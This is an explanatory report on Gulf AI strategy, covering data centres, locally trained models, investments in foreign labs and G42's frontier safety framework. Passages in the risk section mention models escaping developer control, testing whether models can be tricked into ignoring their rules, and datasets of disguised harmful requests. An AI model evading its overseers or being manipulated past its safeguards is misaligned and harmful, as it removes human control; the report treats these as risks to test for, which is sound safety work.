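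The risk also depends on a data centre's location and the type of work it does. Oxagon is well over 1,000 kilometres from Iran, which gives defenders more warning, although some Iranian missiles can reach it. A company training a model saves its progress regularly and can resume elsewhere after a strike if it can find other chips, so the Gulf remains a reasonable place for training as long as somebody accepts the financial risk. Banks, hospitals and other customers whose services must never stop cannot wait months to resume, so they now need a live copy outside the region.

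### Relying on Nvidia

The Gulf's plans also depend heavily on one American company, Nvidia. Hancock reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, fell from power in November 2026 after revelations about his private life that also raised suspicions of Chinese espionage. Huang had promoted "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own computing, and knew the Gulf's leaders personally.

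Two analysts whom Hancock interviewed expected existing contracts to survive. Soliman thought the relationship was now "solid and institutional", based on agreements between governments, but expected it to lose some momentum without Huang. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, expected Nvidia to focus more on compliance and make fewer grand announcements. Gulf governments' more immediate worry is that the affair will make Washington slower to approve exports.

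Buying from AMD and Qualcomm gives Humain some bargaining power and partly protects it if Nvidia cannot deliver. The protection is limited because developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it takes work. Humain also still depends on Washington, since AMD's advanced chips fall under the same export controls.

### Data embassies and the Saudi draft law

Foreign governments and companies that store data in the Gulf also worry about who can legally access it. Normally, the courts and police of the country where a server is located can demand access. A "data embassy" is a data centre, or part of one, that the host country agrees to treat somewhat like a foreign embassy, so that another country's law governs the data inside. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, to keep copies of its essential state records safe in case of an invasion or cyberattack.

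Saudi Arabia wants to offer this on a commercial scale. In April 2025 the Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law for a month of public consultation. The draft describes three arrangements:

- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use, under a treaty-like agreement with the kingdom that gives it privileges and immunities.
- An extended hub is run by a company that has an agreement with the foreign government, and that government's law applies there.
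- A virtual hub is an ordinary commercial data centre in which a customer's data falls under the law of a designated foreign country, and Saudi authorities help to carry out that country's court orders.

The draft does not appear to have become law since. A Saudi law normally needs approval from the Council of Ministers and a royal decree, then publication in the official gazette, *Umm Al-Qura*. Until the law is published there, a company should treat the immunities as a proposal and rely only on its own contract or a signed agreement between governments. Even after enactment, the private and extended hubs would still need agreements between the kingdom and individual countries.

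The law could help Humain find foreign customers, who might otherwise hesitate to put sensitive data within reach of Saudi courts. But it would bind only Saudi Arabia. An American cloud company would still have to obey orders from American courts, wherever its servers are. American chip controls would still apply too. A hub that Saudi officials may not enter could also be hard for US inspectors to enter, unless the foreign government agreed in advance to let them in.

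Legal immunity does not protect a data centre from missiles. Estonia chose Luxembourg to host its data embassy because it is a peaceful country far from Russia. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers keep their data under their own country's jurisdiction, but in 2026 an Iranian drone damaged Amazon's data centre there.

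## Training models at home and buying shares in foreign AI companies

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar all train their own AI models and buy shares in leading foreign AI companies. Training gives a state engineers who know how to build a model, and weights that it can run itself. Shares can bring a profit and a relationship with a leading developer, but they have brought little visible control. Neither approach has yet produced a frontier model in the Gulf. The best Gulf-made model on one independent index scored 31 in October 2026, while the leading American models scored 53.

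Governments might want their own model weights because access to a foreign company's model can be cut off. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, days after release because of a US export-control directive. It restored access worldwide in July. *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, argues that the episode showed how quickly a country can lose a model it only rents over the internet.

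### The UAE trains from scratch

The UAE has the longest record of training its own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, then the largest model whose weights anyone could download. The institute has since turned to smaller models. Its 2026 model, Falcon-H1-Arabic, has up to 34 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

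The strongest Emirati models now come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). On 3 September 2026 its Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The university built its earlier K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen but trained K2 Horizon from scratch. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes training on up to 22 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) using Nvidia's H200 chips.

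"From scratch" means that the team did not start from anyone else's weights, but it did copy the depth, width and attention layout of Alibaba's Qwen3 models for three of the six models. About 10 trillion of the training tokens are synthetic, meaning that other models generated them.

The report gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the computing power used in training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. The largest model is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 23.6 billion of its parameters for any one token, and it was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before its final tuning. That comes to 6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The 32-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on more text, so it took nearly twice as many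 operations. The same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon 180B, trained three years earlier. The UAE's progress since then has therefore come more from better methods and data than from bigger training runs.

Anyone may use K2 Horizon commercially under the Apache 2.0 licence. The team also promised to publish the training data, which most developers of downloadable models keep secret. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that this data was still missing. The November report lists 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 intermediate versions of the models. These make K2 Horizon unusually useful to researchers, but the team earns no licence fees from giving it away.

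Jais 3, from November 2026, is the Arabic version of K2 Horizon. MBZUAI built it with the American chip company Cerebras and the firm Inception42. *Jais 3* (2026) describes how the team trained each finished K2 Horizon model further on Arabic, mixing in some of the original training data so that the model would keep its other skills. This raised the average Arabic score by 9 to 35 points, depending on model size. In the team's own tests, the largest version is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic.

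### Saudi Arabia commissions a model from China

Humain took over the Saudi model ALLaM from SDAIA. Three of the first four ALLaM models started from the weights of Meta's Llama 2, and the other, with 7 billion parameters, was trained from scratch, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026). A later version with 34 billion parameters runs Humain Chat, the company's public chatbot. Humain also sells Humain One, a product for businesses, and Horizon computers, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

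Humain relied on the Chinese company MiniMax to make its most capable Arabic model, humain-m3, which it announced on the same day that MBZUAI released K2 Horizon. GDN Online reported that MiniMax further trained its own M3 model, released in June, on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. Humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time.

The Arabic training took only about three months from the release of the base model. Training on a trillion tokens with 23 billion active parameters needs about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly 6% of what K2 Horizon's largest model took. By Humain's own published scores, the resulting model averaged 89.4% on seven public Arabic tests, 9 points above the original M3 and about 2 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

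It is less clear what skills the kingdom gained. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told the state-linked *Global Times* that the Saudi side gets infrastructure it can control, upgrade and adapt (Liu, 2026, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*). Once Humain holds the weights, it does control the model, in the sense that MiniMax cannot switch it off. Upgrading the model is harder, because if MiniMax's engineers did the training, Humain will have to hire similar people or go back to MiniMax for the next version.

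Humain offers humain-m3 only as a research preview and plans to release the weights under MiniMax's licence after more safety work, according to MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches 428B-Parameter Arabic AI Model With Minimax*. A Saudi national model will then carry a Chinese company's licence terms. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships.

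Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, reported Humain's promise that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be "available in Saudi Arabia" in December. That wording could equally describe a Saudi model or a foreign one running on Saudi computers, so the announcement is not evidence that Humain can train a model of that size.

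### Qatar works with 256 chips

Qatar's model is Fanar. The Qatar Computing Research Institute developed it with money from the communications ministry and described the first version in *Fanar* (2025). That version included a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens of Arabic, English and code. Fanar also recognises speech in several dialects and makes images. A separate system for religious questions looks up Islamic sources before it answers.

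*Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes the second generation of Fanar, built with 256 Nvidia H100 chips, and emphasises that the institute designed and runs every component with "no dependency on external AI providers". The institute does operate the system independently, but it adapted the main language model from Google's downloadable Gemma 3. Google cannot withdraw the copy the institute already has, so the institute depends on Google's past work and on Google's willingness to publish a successor.

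Washington has promised to approve 100,000 chips for Qai, almost 400 times as many as Fanar's team had. However, Qatar would have to decide to give its researchers some of that capacity.

| Model | Developer | Largest size | Starting point | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Arabic (2026) | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | 34 billion | The institute's own Falcon-H1 | Downloadable, institute's licence |
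| K2 Horizon (September 2026) | MBZUAI, UAE | 375 billion | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais 3 (November 2026) | MBZUAI, Cerebras and Inception42 | 375 billion | K2 Horizon | Downloadable |
| ALLaM 34B (2025) | SDAIA, then Humain, Saudi Arabia | 34 billion | Earlier versions mostly from Llama 2 | Used through Humain Chat |
| humain-m3 (September 2026) | MiniMax, for Humain | 428 billion | MiniMax-M3 | Preview; MiniMax licence planned |
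| Fanar 2.0 (March 2026) | Qatar Computing Research Institute | 27 billion | Gemma 3 | Run by the institute |

### How far from the frontier?

The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. K2 Horizon's largest model scored 47 at its launch in September, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). By late October its score had fallen to 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder, which lowers every model's score.

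Comparing K2 Horizon's old score of 47 with current scores would badly overrate the model. On version 4.3 of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 53. The strongest downloadable models were Chinese. GLM-5.3 Flash ranked third among them with 42, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36. K2 Horizon's newer score of 31 probably comes from this version or one close to it. That puts it about 22 points behind the frontier and at least 11 behind the best downloadable models, but well above the median of 18 for large downloadable models.

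K2 Horizon does better in the university's report, where it comes first or second on most coding and agent tests. But the developers chose the tests, and the four rivals in that comparison, including GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, came out around the same time or earlier. K2 Horizon is weaker at expert-level science, according to the report. Its most impressive feature may be its efficiency, since most of those rivals are larger.

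### Why Arabic needs its own tests

A good score in English does not guarantee good Arabic. On one multilingual exam, Meta's Llama 3.3 was 14.7 points less accurate in Arabic than in English, and Qwen3-32B was 6.9 points less accurate, according to figures cited in *Jais 3*. Arabic also varies with how it is used. People write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but speak regional dialects, and many type those dialects in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi. A model that writes formal Arabic well may still misunderstand a customer who uses a dialect.

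Many Arabic tests are unreliable. Some contain outdated answers, such as one that gives NATO 15 members when it has 32. The Jais team had three AI models check the 15 sets of test questions it used, and removed the 5.3% of questions that all three flagged as faulty. Humain-m3 leads its American rivals by only about 2 points, and that lead could easily disappear if its seven tests had a similar share of faulty questions.

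The scoring method can matter even more. Most Arabic leaderboards score a model on the probability it gives to each multiple-choice option, not on the answer it writes. This suits older models but not newer ones that reason at length before they answer. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 36.8, below a Google model with about one-hundredth as many parameters. This is more likely because the tests suited gpt-oss-120b badly than because the smaller model knows more Arabic.

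Using AI models to grade free answers avoids that problem, but the graders may not know Arabic well enough. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, tested Humain Chat in formal Arabic and five dialects and used three American models to score its 115 answers. They rated it well, but the answers came from only 23 prompts, each repeated five times. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* found that ALLaM, used as a grader, rarely agreed with general-purpose models, and suggests that Arabic may need specialist graders. However, ALLaM may simply have been a poor grader. Native speakers from several countries would have to mark the same answers to settle this.

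Despite these problems, the results consistently suggest that adapting a strong general model currently gives better Arabic than building a smaller Arabic model. In *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026), an adapted version of China's DeepSeek-R1 averaged 80.2 on seven Arabic tests, against 74.9 for Falcon-H1-Arabic. Jais 3 and humain-m3 are also adapted from general models, though the UAE, unlike Saudi Arabia, made its own.

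### What the funds own

Gulf investors have bought into most of the leading American developers. These are the main publicly announced purchases up to February 2026:

| Investor | Developer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala (UAE) | Anthropic | About $500 million of shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, 2024 |
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | Part of a $6.6 billion round, October 2024 |
| MGX | xAI | Part of a $6 billion round, December 2024, and a $20 billion round, January 2026 |
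| MGX | Anthropic | One of the lead investors in a $30 billion round, February 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | Part of the same two rounds as MGX |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Part of a $13 billion round, September 2025, and the $30 billion round |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $3 billion in the $20 billion round |
| Humain | Luma AI, a maker of video models | Lead investor in a $900 million round, November 2025 |

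Most of these figures are for whole funding rounds, because the companies' announcements do not give each investor's share, so adding up the table would not show how much the Gulf has spent. MGX was also one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre venture, in January 2025. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, invested in Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

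The holdings are small as a share of each company. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, so the more than 30 investors in that round together bought about 8% of the company. Humain called itself a significant minority shareholder in xAI, but its $3 billion was worth a little over 1% at xAI's reported valuation of about $230 billion. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since bought xAI, and Humain's shares have become SpaceX shares.

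None of these announced deals gave a Gulf investor a board seat. Microsoft, by comparison, got one at G42 when it invested $1.5 billion. American law is part of the reason. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review even a small foreign stake in a sensitive technology company if it comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets, so a fund that wants a quick deal has a reason to forgo both. At Anthropic, shareholders also have less power than usual, because an independent trust with no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board.

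Soliman argues that the investments give Gulf states insight into new technology and create opportunities for collaboration and technology transfer. There is reasonable evidence of opportunities for collaboration, since OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE and xAI plans a Saudi data centre with Humain. But both developers also wanted Gulf electricity and buildings, and might have come without the investment. There is little public sign of technology transfer, such as a Gulf team learning how OpenAI trains its models.

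Profit is easier to show, since Anthropic's shares nearly doubled in value between its September 2025 and February 2026 funding rounds, though the gain is only on paper until the investor can sell.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money caused the most public argument, because the company had presented itself as more careful than its rivals. When FTX's administrators were selling its Anthropic shares in early 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Mubadala was allowed to buy shares, but without voting rights. That October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that democracies should keep an advantage in AI over authoritarian states.

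In July 2025 WIRED published a message from Amodei to staff saying that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar after all. He conceded that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

His main reason was the cost of staying at the frontier. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up without some of it. Its competitors were already taking the money. He argued that Anthropic had wanted a rule against anyone doing so, but could consistently take the money once that rule had failed. He wanted the investment to be purely financial, with no control for the investors.

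The obvious moral objection is that the profits go to ruling families who jail critics and allow no competitive elections. Amodei accepted this downside without denying it. His reply depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and every developer can believe the same about itself.

A more practical objection is that money can bring influence without any formal rights. Amodei raised this himself, saying that an investor who might join the next round has "soft power" because the company will hesitate to offend it. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for any. This is difficult for a company that needs new money every few months, because it has to refuse again each time.

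Later events support part of that worry. In well under a year, Gulf money went from an exception to a regular part of Anthropic's fundraising. The Qatar Investment Authority invested within two months, and by February 2026 MGX had become a lead investor.

There is no public evidence that Gulf investment changed Anthropic's behaviour. In January 2026 Amodei still compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but this is a weak test of Gulf influence because Gulf states gain when China cannot get chips. A better test would be whether Anthropic publicly opposed something Abu Dhabi or Doha wanted, such as looser export rules for the Gulf itself. Anthropic was not on the list of American companies that can bring chips into the UAE without a licence, so its Gulf shareholders do not seem to have secured a large Anthropic data centre there.

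### What holds back a Gulf frontier model

Chips used to be the clearest limit, but for the UAE they matter less now. At typical efficiency, the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in 2025 could repeat the main training run of K2 Horizon's largest model in about a day. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 200 times as many as the K2 Horizon run. The same chips could do that in roughly six months. Real projects need several times more computing for experiments, failed runs and synthetic data, but a project of that size is still feasible.

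Training models at home competes with renting chips to outside customers. OpenAI and other customers will take much of the capacity in Abu Dhabi. Humain has agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for the models of Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. At the ratio of chips to power in Humain's October deal with Nvidia, that is about 16,000 chips. Renting them out brings in money now, while training a frontier model at home would tie them up for months with no certain return.

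Talent is probably the tightest constraint. The institute behind K2 Horizon works in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, which helps it recruit people who do not want to move to the Gulf. Its team can manage a long training run. The K2 Horizon report describes 40 times when engineers or their software had to rewind the largest model's run to an earlier point. Saudi Arabia has no publicly known team like this, and commissioning a model from MiniMax does not give it one.

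The scarcity of Arabic data limits the quality of a model's Arabic more than its general ability. A model can learn mathematics and programming from English, but translated conversations are a poor guide to how people in Muscat or Doha speak. *Fanar 2.0* estimates that Arabic makes up only about 0.5% of the web. About 19% of the data for Jais 3's further training was natural Arabic text, and about twice as much was translated or synthetic Arabic.

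Export terms affect Saudi Arabia most. Humain still needs licences for its chips, and working with MiniMax could complicate getting them. If Humain let MiniMax train large models on American chips in Riyadh, the November 2026 rule on remote access by companies with Chinese parents could apply.

A Gulf team would have overcome these limits if it trained a model from scratch on chips in the Gulf, and the model scored within two or three points of the leaders on the same version of an independent index at release. The team would need to repeat this with its next model, because a good result can soon be surpassed, as Falcon 180B's was. A realistic earlier milestone would be for K2 Horizon's successor to outperform the best downloadable Chinese models. Attracting customers would be another sign of progress. In October, only one company was offering K2 Horizon's largest model over the internet,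 and it charged nothing.

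## How Gulf developers and governments handle frontier AI risk

By early 2026, twelve AI developers had published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. G42 was the only Gulf developer among them. The region's strongest models come from other organisations, which G42's framework does not bind. The UAE has a laboratory that tests the security of AI products, but the best-known laws on frontier developers are European and American.

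Frontier risk is the danger that a very capable model helps someone cause harm on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or that it escapes its developer's control. To manage it, a developer has to:

1. Name the capabilities that could cause severe harm.
2. Test each model for them. Testers have to try hard, using extra training and software tools, because an attacker would.
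3. Set thresholds in advance and decide what will happen if a model reaches them.
4. Protect the weights, since a thief who copies them can strip out the model's safeguards.
5. Decide who may use the model, and be willing to withhold it.
6. Report incidents.
7. Let outsiders check the tests and whether the company kept its word.

METR, an American research group that tests AI models, compares the twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which starts with capability thresholds.

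### What two Emirati developers promised in Seoul

G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government announced 16 signatories that day, and four more companies joined later. None of the 20 is Saudi or Qatari, though Humain and Qai did not exist then.

The signatories promised to assess their models' risks before release, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what they would do if a model reached them. If they could not keep the risk below a threshold, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty, but each signatory was supposed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France (*New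 voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*).

G42 released its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before that summit opened. The Technology Innovation Institute missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) both list it among six signatories that had published no framework. The latter includes notes from early 2026.

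The institute's possible excuse is that it now builds fairly small models far from the frontier, although it released the record-sized Falcon 180B only eight months before signing. If it no longer considers itself a frontier developer, it could explain that in a page.

### How G42 tests a model

G42's framework covers two dangers, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. The company initially considered autonomous operation in specialised fields as well, then worked with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit, to narrow the list based on each capability's potential impact and how easily testers could measure it. G42 may later add autonomous operation and large-scale manipulation. The list does not include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or models that evade human control.

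A model reaches G42's biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a weapon, or helps to design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. G42 does not put numbers on "substantially" or "critical".

Testing has up to three stages:

1. G42 compares its model with an outside one that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold. If G42's model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too.
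2. Otherwise G42 runs preliminary tests, such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking.
3. If these cannot rule out a dangerous capability, G42 tests in depth. It compares the model's answers on biological weapons with those of experts, and has the model attack protected computers in a safe environment. A more ambitious option is to have people carry out harmless laboratory experiments with and without the model's help.

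If a new G42 model scored 40% on a biology benchmark, and evaluators had cleared an outside model that scored 55%, G42 could stop at the first stage. If its model scored 60%, G42 would have to go on to the preliminary tests. The framework sets no pass mark for those tests, so G42's staff decide whether a score is worrying after they have seen it.

G42's in-depth tests include giving the model extra training and software tools, to avoid underestimating its capabilities. G42 may also test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages. This is sensible, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Arabic.

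### What happens at a threshold

G42 has four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for the security of model weights:

| Level | Deployment | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic documentation, a channel for reporting incidents, staff training | No special measures; G42 may publish the weights |
| 2 | Live filters on prompts and answers, later review of stored conversations, gradual release | Access by role and from approved locations, separate networks, simulated attacks |
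| 3 | Anomaly detection, encrypted data, adversarial tests with subject experts | Approval by several people for sensitive operations, encrypted weights, regular key changes |
| 4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

A model that reaches either threshold needs both deployment level 2 and security level 2. If G42 cannot meet the deployment level, it must restrict the model's release. If it cannot meet the security level, it must pause development of the model's capabilities. G42 must also define a more advanced threshold that would trigger level 3.

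G42's security levels differ less than their names suggest. At level 2, G42 already aims to make theft "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored attackers. Levels 3 and 4 have almost the same aim, which is to resist concerted theft attempts with state support. The level 2 measures look too weak for that level's aim, because G42 does not require encryption of the weights until level 3.

Level 2 of G42's framework would also prevent the company from openly releasing a model that reached a threshold, because anyone could then download the weights that the level is meant to protect. Yet G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" when the company joined an alliance started by Nvidia in July 2026, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*.

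### Who decides, and who checks

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board reviews safety tests, risk assessments and incidents. Its four members all work for the company: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI. G42's executive committee must approve any change they propose to the framework. The framework does not give the company's board of directors a role in overseeing these decisions.

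G42 promises annual internal and external audits, and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. It plans to share non-sensitive incident information with government bodies, and will give the UAE government more detail about the framework than it publishes. But the government is not a very independent check on G42, because Sheikh Tahnoun holds senior positions in both.

G42 keeps most of its test results internal. It reports on its most advanced models at least every six months, but only to its governance board and executive committee. It promises the public an annual transparency report. By December 2026, it should have published at least one of these and produced about three internal reports. G42's web page for the framework has no test results, and the only download is the framework itself. A transparency report may exist elsewhere, but the page doesn't show whether G42 has ever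 tested a model under the framework.

### A good score, with a conflict of interest

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). The median was 18%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper.

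G42's rank depends heavily on its 38% score for governance, which makes up a quarter of the total. It averaged about 20% on the other three parts (identifying, analysing and treating risk), which would put it fifth. It scored 90% for both its use of external auditors and the aims of its security levels, though the second mark seems generous given how much the levels overlap. It scored zero for plans to ensure that an advanced model does not act against its developer's intentions.

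The scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more than it publishes or break its promises. They also found that a developer that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, more than double G42's score.

### The models outside the framework

K2 Horizon comes from MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university that did not sign the Seoul commitments. G42 has worked with the university, but G42's framework applies to the company's own models.

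| Developer | Signed in Seoul? | Framework by early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes, February 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No |
| MBZUAI | No | No |
| SDAIA | No | No |
| Humain | No; founded in 2025 | No |
| Qai | No; founded in 2025 | No |

K2 Horizon and Humain's humain-m3 came out in September 2026, after this count, so their developers may have written frameworks since. Humain is holding back humain-m3's weights for more safety work and has not said which tests the model must pass before it releases the weights.

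MiniMax, which trained humain-m3, did sign the Seoul commitments, but by early 2026 it had not published a safety framework either. Humain-m3, Saudi Arabia's most capable Arabic model, therefore came from two companies with no published thresholds. Qatar's Fanar is in a slightly better position because Google, which made its base model, has a framework. But the Qatari team trained that model further, which can weaken safeguards, so Google's tests would not be enough to show that Fanar is safe.

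### What the governments can test

An AI safety institute is a public body with the staff and computers to test advanced models, ideally before release. Ten governments and blocs formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024, none of them from the Gulf. *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*, published in July 2025 by the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) in Dubai, proposed an Emirati institute. It would research AI security, develop ways to verify how people use AI, and coordinate with other countries. There is no public sign that the UAE government has since set it up.

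A new centre's name can be misleading about whether it works on AI safety. In January 2026 the Technology Innovation Institute and the World Economic Forum announced an "Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies". Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’* describes it as part of the Forum's network of centres on new technology, not as a body for testing dangerous AI. An official document giving a centre that task, a budget and access to models would be stronger evidence that it is a safety institute.

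The UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab comes closer. The country's Cyber Security Council set up the lab with Open Innovation AI and the American company Cisco, and governs it, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*. Open Innovation AI lists six areas of testing, including attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, leaks of private data, tampering with a model's weights, and the risks of AI agents that use software tools. Systems that pass get a national certification mark.

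These are useful checks for a bank or ministry that is about to install a chatbot, and the same engineers could learn to test for dangerous capabilities. But the published list does not include testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The lab serves organisations that use AI, so a developer could release a model's weights without having the lab test it.

Testing agreements with foreign developers would be another way to build skills. American and British institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Abu Dhabi has a close relationship with OpenAI, but the agreements they signed in November 2026 covered government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The emirate could ask for early access to models when it next negotiates.

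Stelling and colleagues found only two jurisdictions whose laws referred to frontier safety frameworks, the European Union and California. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. Saudi Arabia has since announced a single national approach to AI risk, but it would be comparable to these laws only if it required developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

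Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency would be better suited to run such tests than Saudi Arabia's SDAIA, which has built its own models.

### Safety research in Arabic

Gulf researchers have studied harmful answers in Arabic more than weapons or loss of control. In *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024), Ashraf, Wang and colleagues at MBZUAI compiled 5,799 questions adapted to the Arab world and tested five models on them. Some questions are direct requests for something harmful, some are disguised requests, and others are harmless but contain sensitive words, to test whether models refuse too much. The models differed substantially in how safely they answered.

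The team judged answers on controversial topics from both a government's and an opposition's point of view. This matters in the Gulf because officials may consider ordinary political criticism dangerous, and a safety test that used only the government's view would reward censorship.

In Qatar, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar built a filter for Arabic and English chatbots, which they describe in *FanarGuard* (2025). They used AI models to score more than 468,000 pairs of prompts and responses for harmlessness and cultural fit, and trained the filter on those scores. They also collected human ratings of answers to more than 1,000 culturally sensitive prompts. The filter's scores were closer to the human ratings than the raters' were to one another, which is a good result, though it may partly reflect wide disagreement among the raters.

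The filter was trained on scores from AI models. ALLaM's disagreements with other graders suggest that such scores may depend heavily on which model assigns them.

This research matters for frontier risk because G42's level 2 depends on filters that recognise dangerous requests. A filter that works only in English and formal Arabic would miss those requests in Gulf dialect. None of the research measures whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

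### Do trailing models need frontier rules?

One view is that states whose models are well behind the frontier need little frontier regulation. K2 Horizon trails the leading American models and also Chinese ones that anyone can download, so someone looking for help with a weapon would gain little from choosing it. Each K2 Horizon model was also trained with less than half of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. California's law on frontier models has a higher threshold of 10²⁶.

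Strict rules would also burden small teams. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a lighter template for such developers that starts with preliminary tests that need few resources. G42's first stage takes a similar approach.

The weakness of this view is that a model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A Gulf model that lagged the leaders by 18 months could be similarly capable by now. As the leading models improve, evaluators will also definitively clear fewer of them, leaving G42 with fewer recent models to use for comparison.

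General scores also measure little of what specialised models can do. A system trained on DNA and proteins might be useless at conversation but very good at designing a virus. G42 includes such systems in its framework but admits that there is less research on how to test them.

The argument that better Chinese models already exist is strong for any one release, but every developer outside the top few can use it. Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure their risk against competitors could weaken standards together. Light rules for Gulf developers therefore seem reasonable for now, as long as they include cheap tests before every release of weights, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

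### What a host state owes

The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), by contrast, argues that the UAE's new role as a computing hub brings responsibilities, and notes that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of Abu Dhabi. A country that hosts data centres may have to deal with frontier models long before its own developers can build one.

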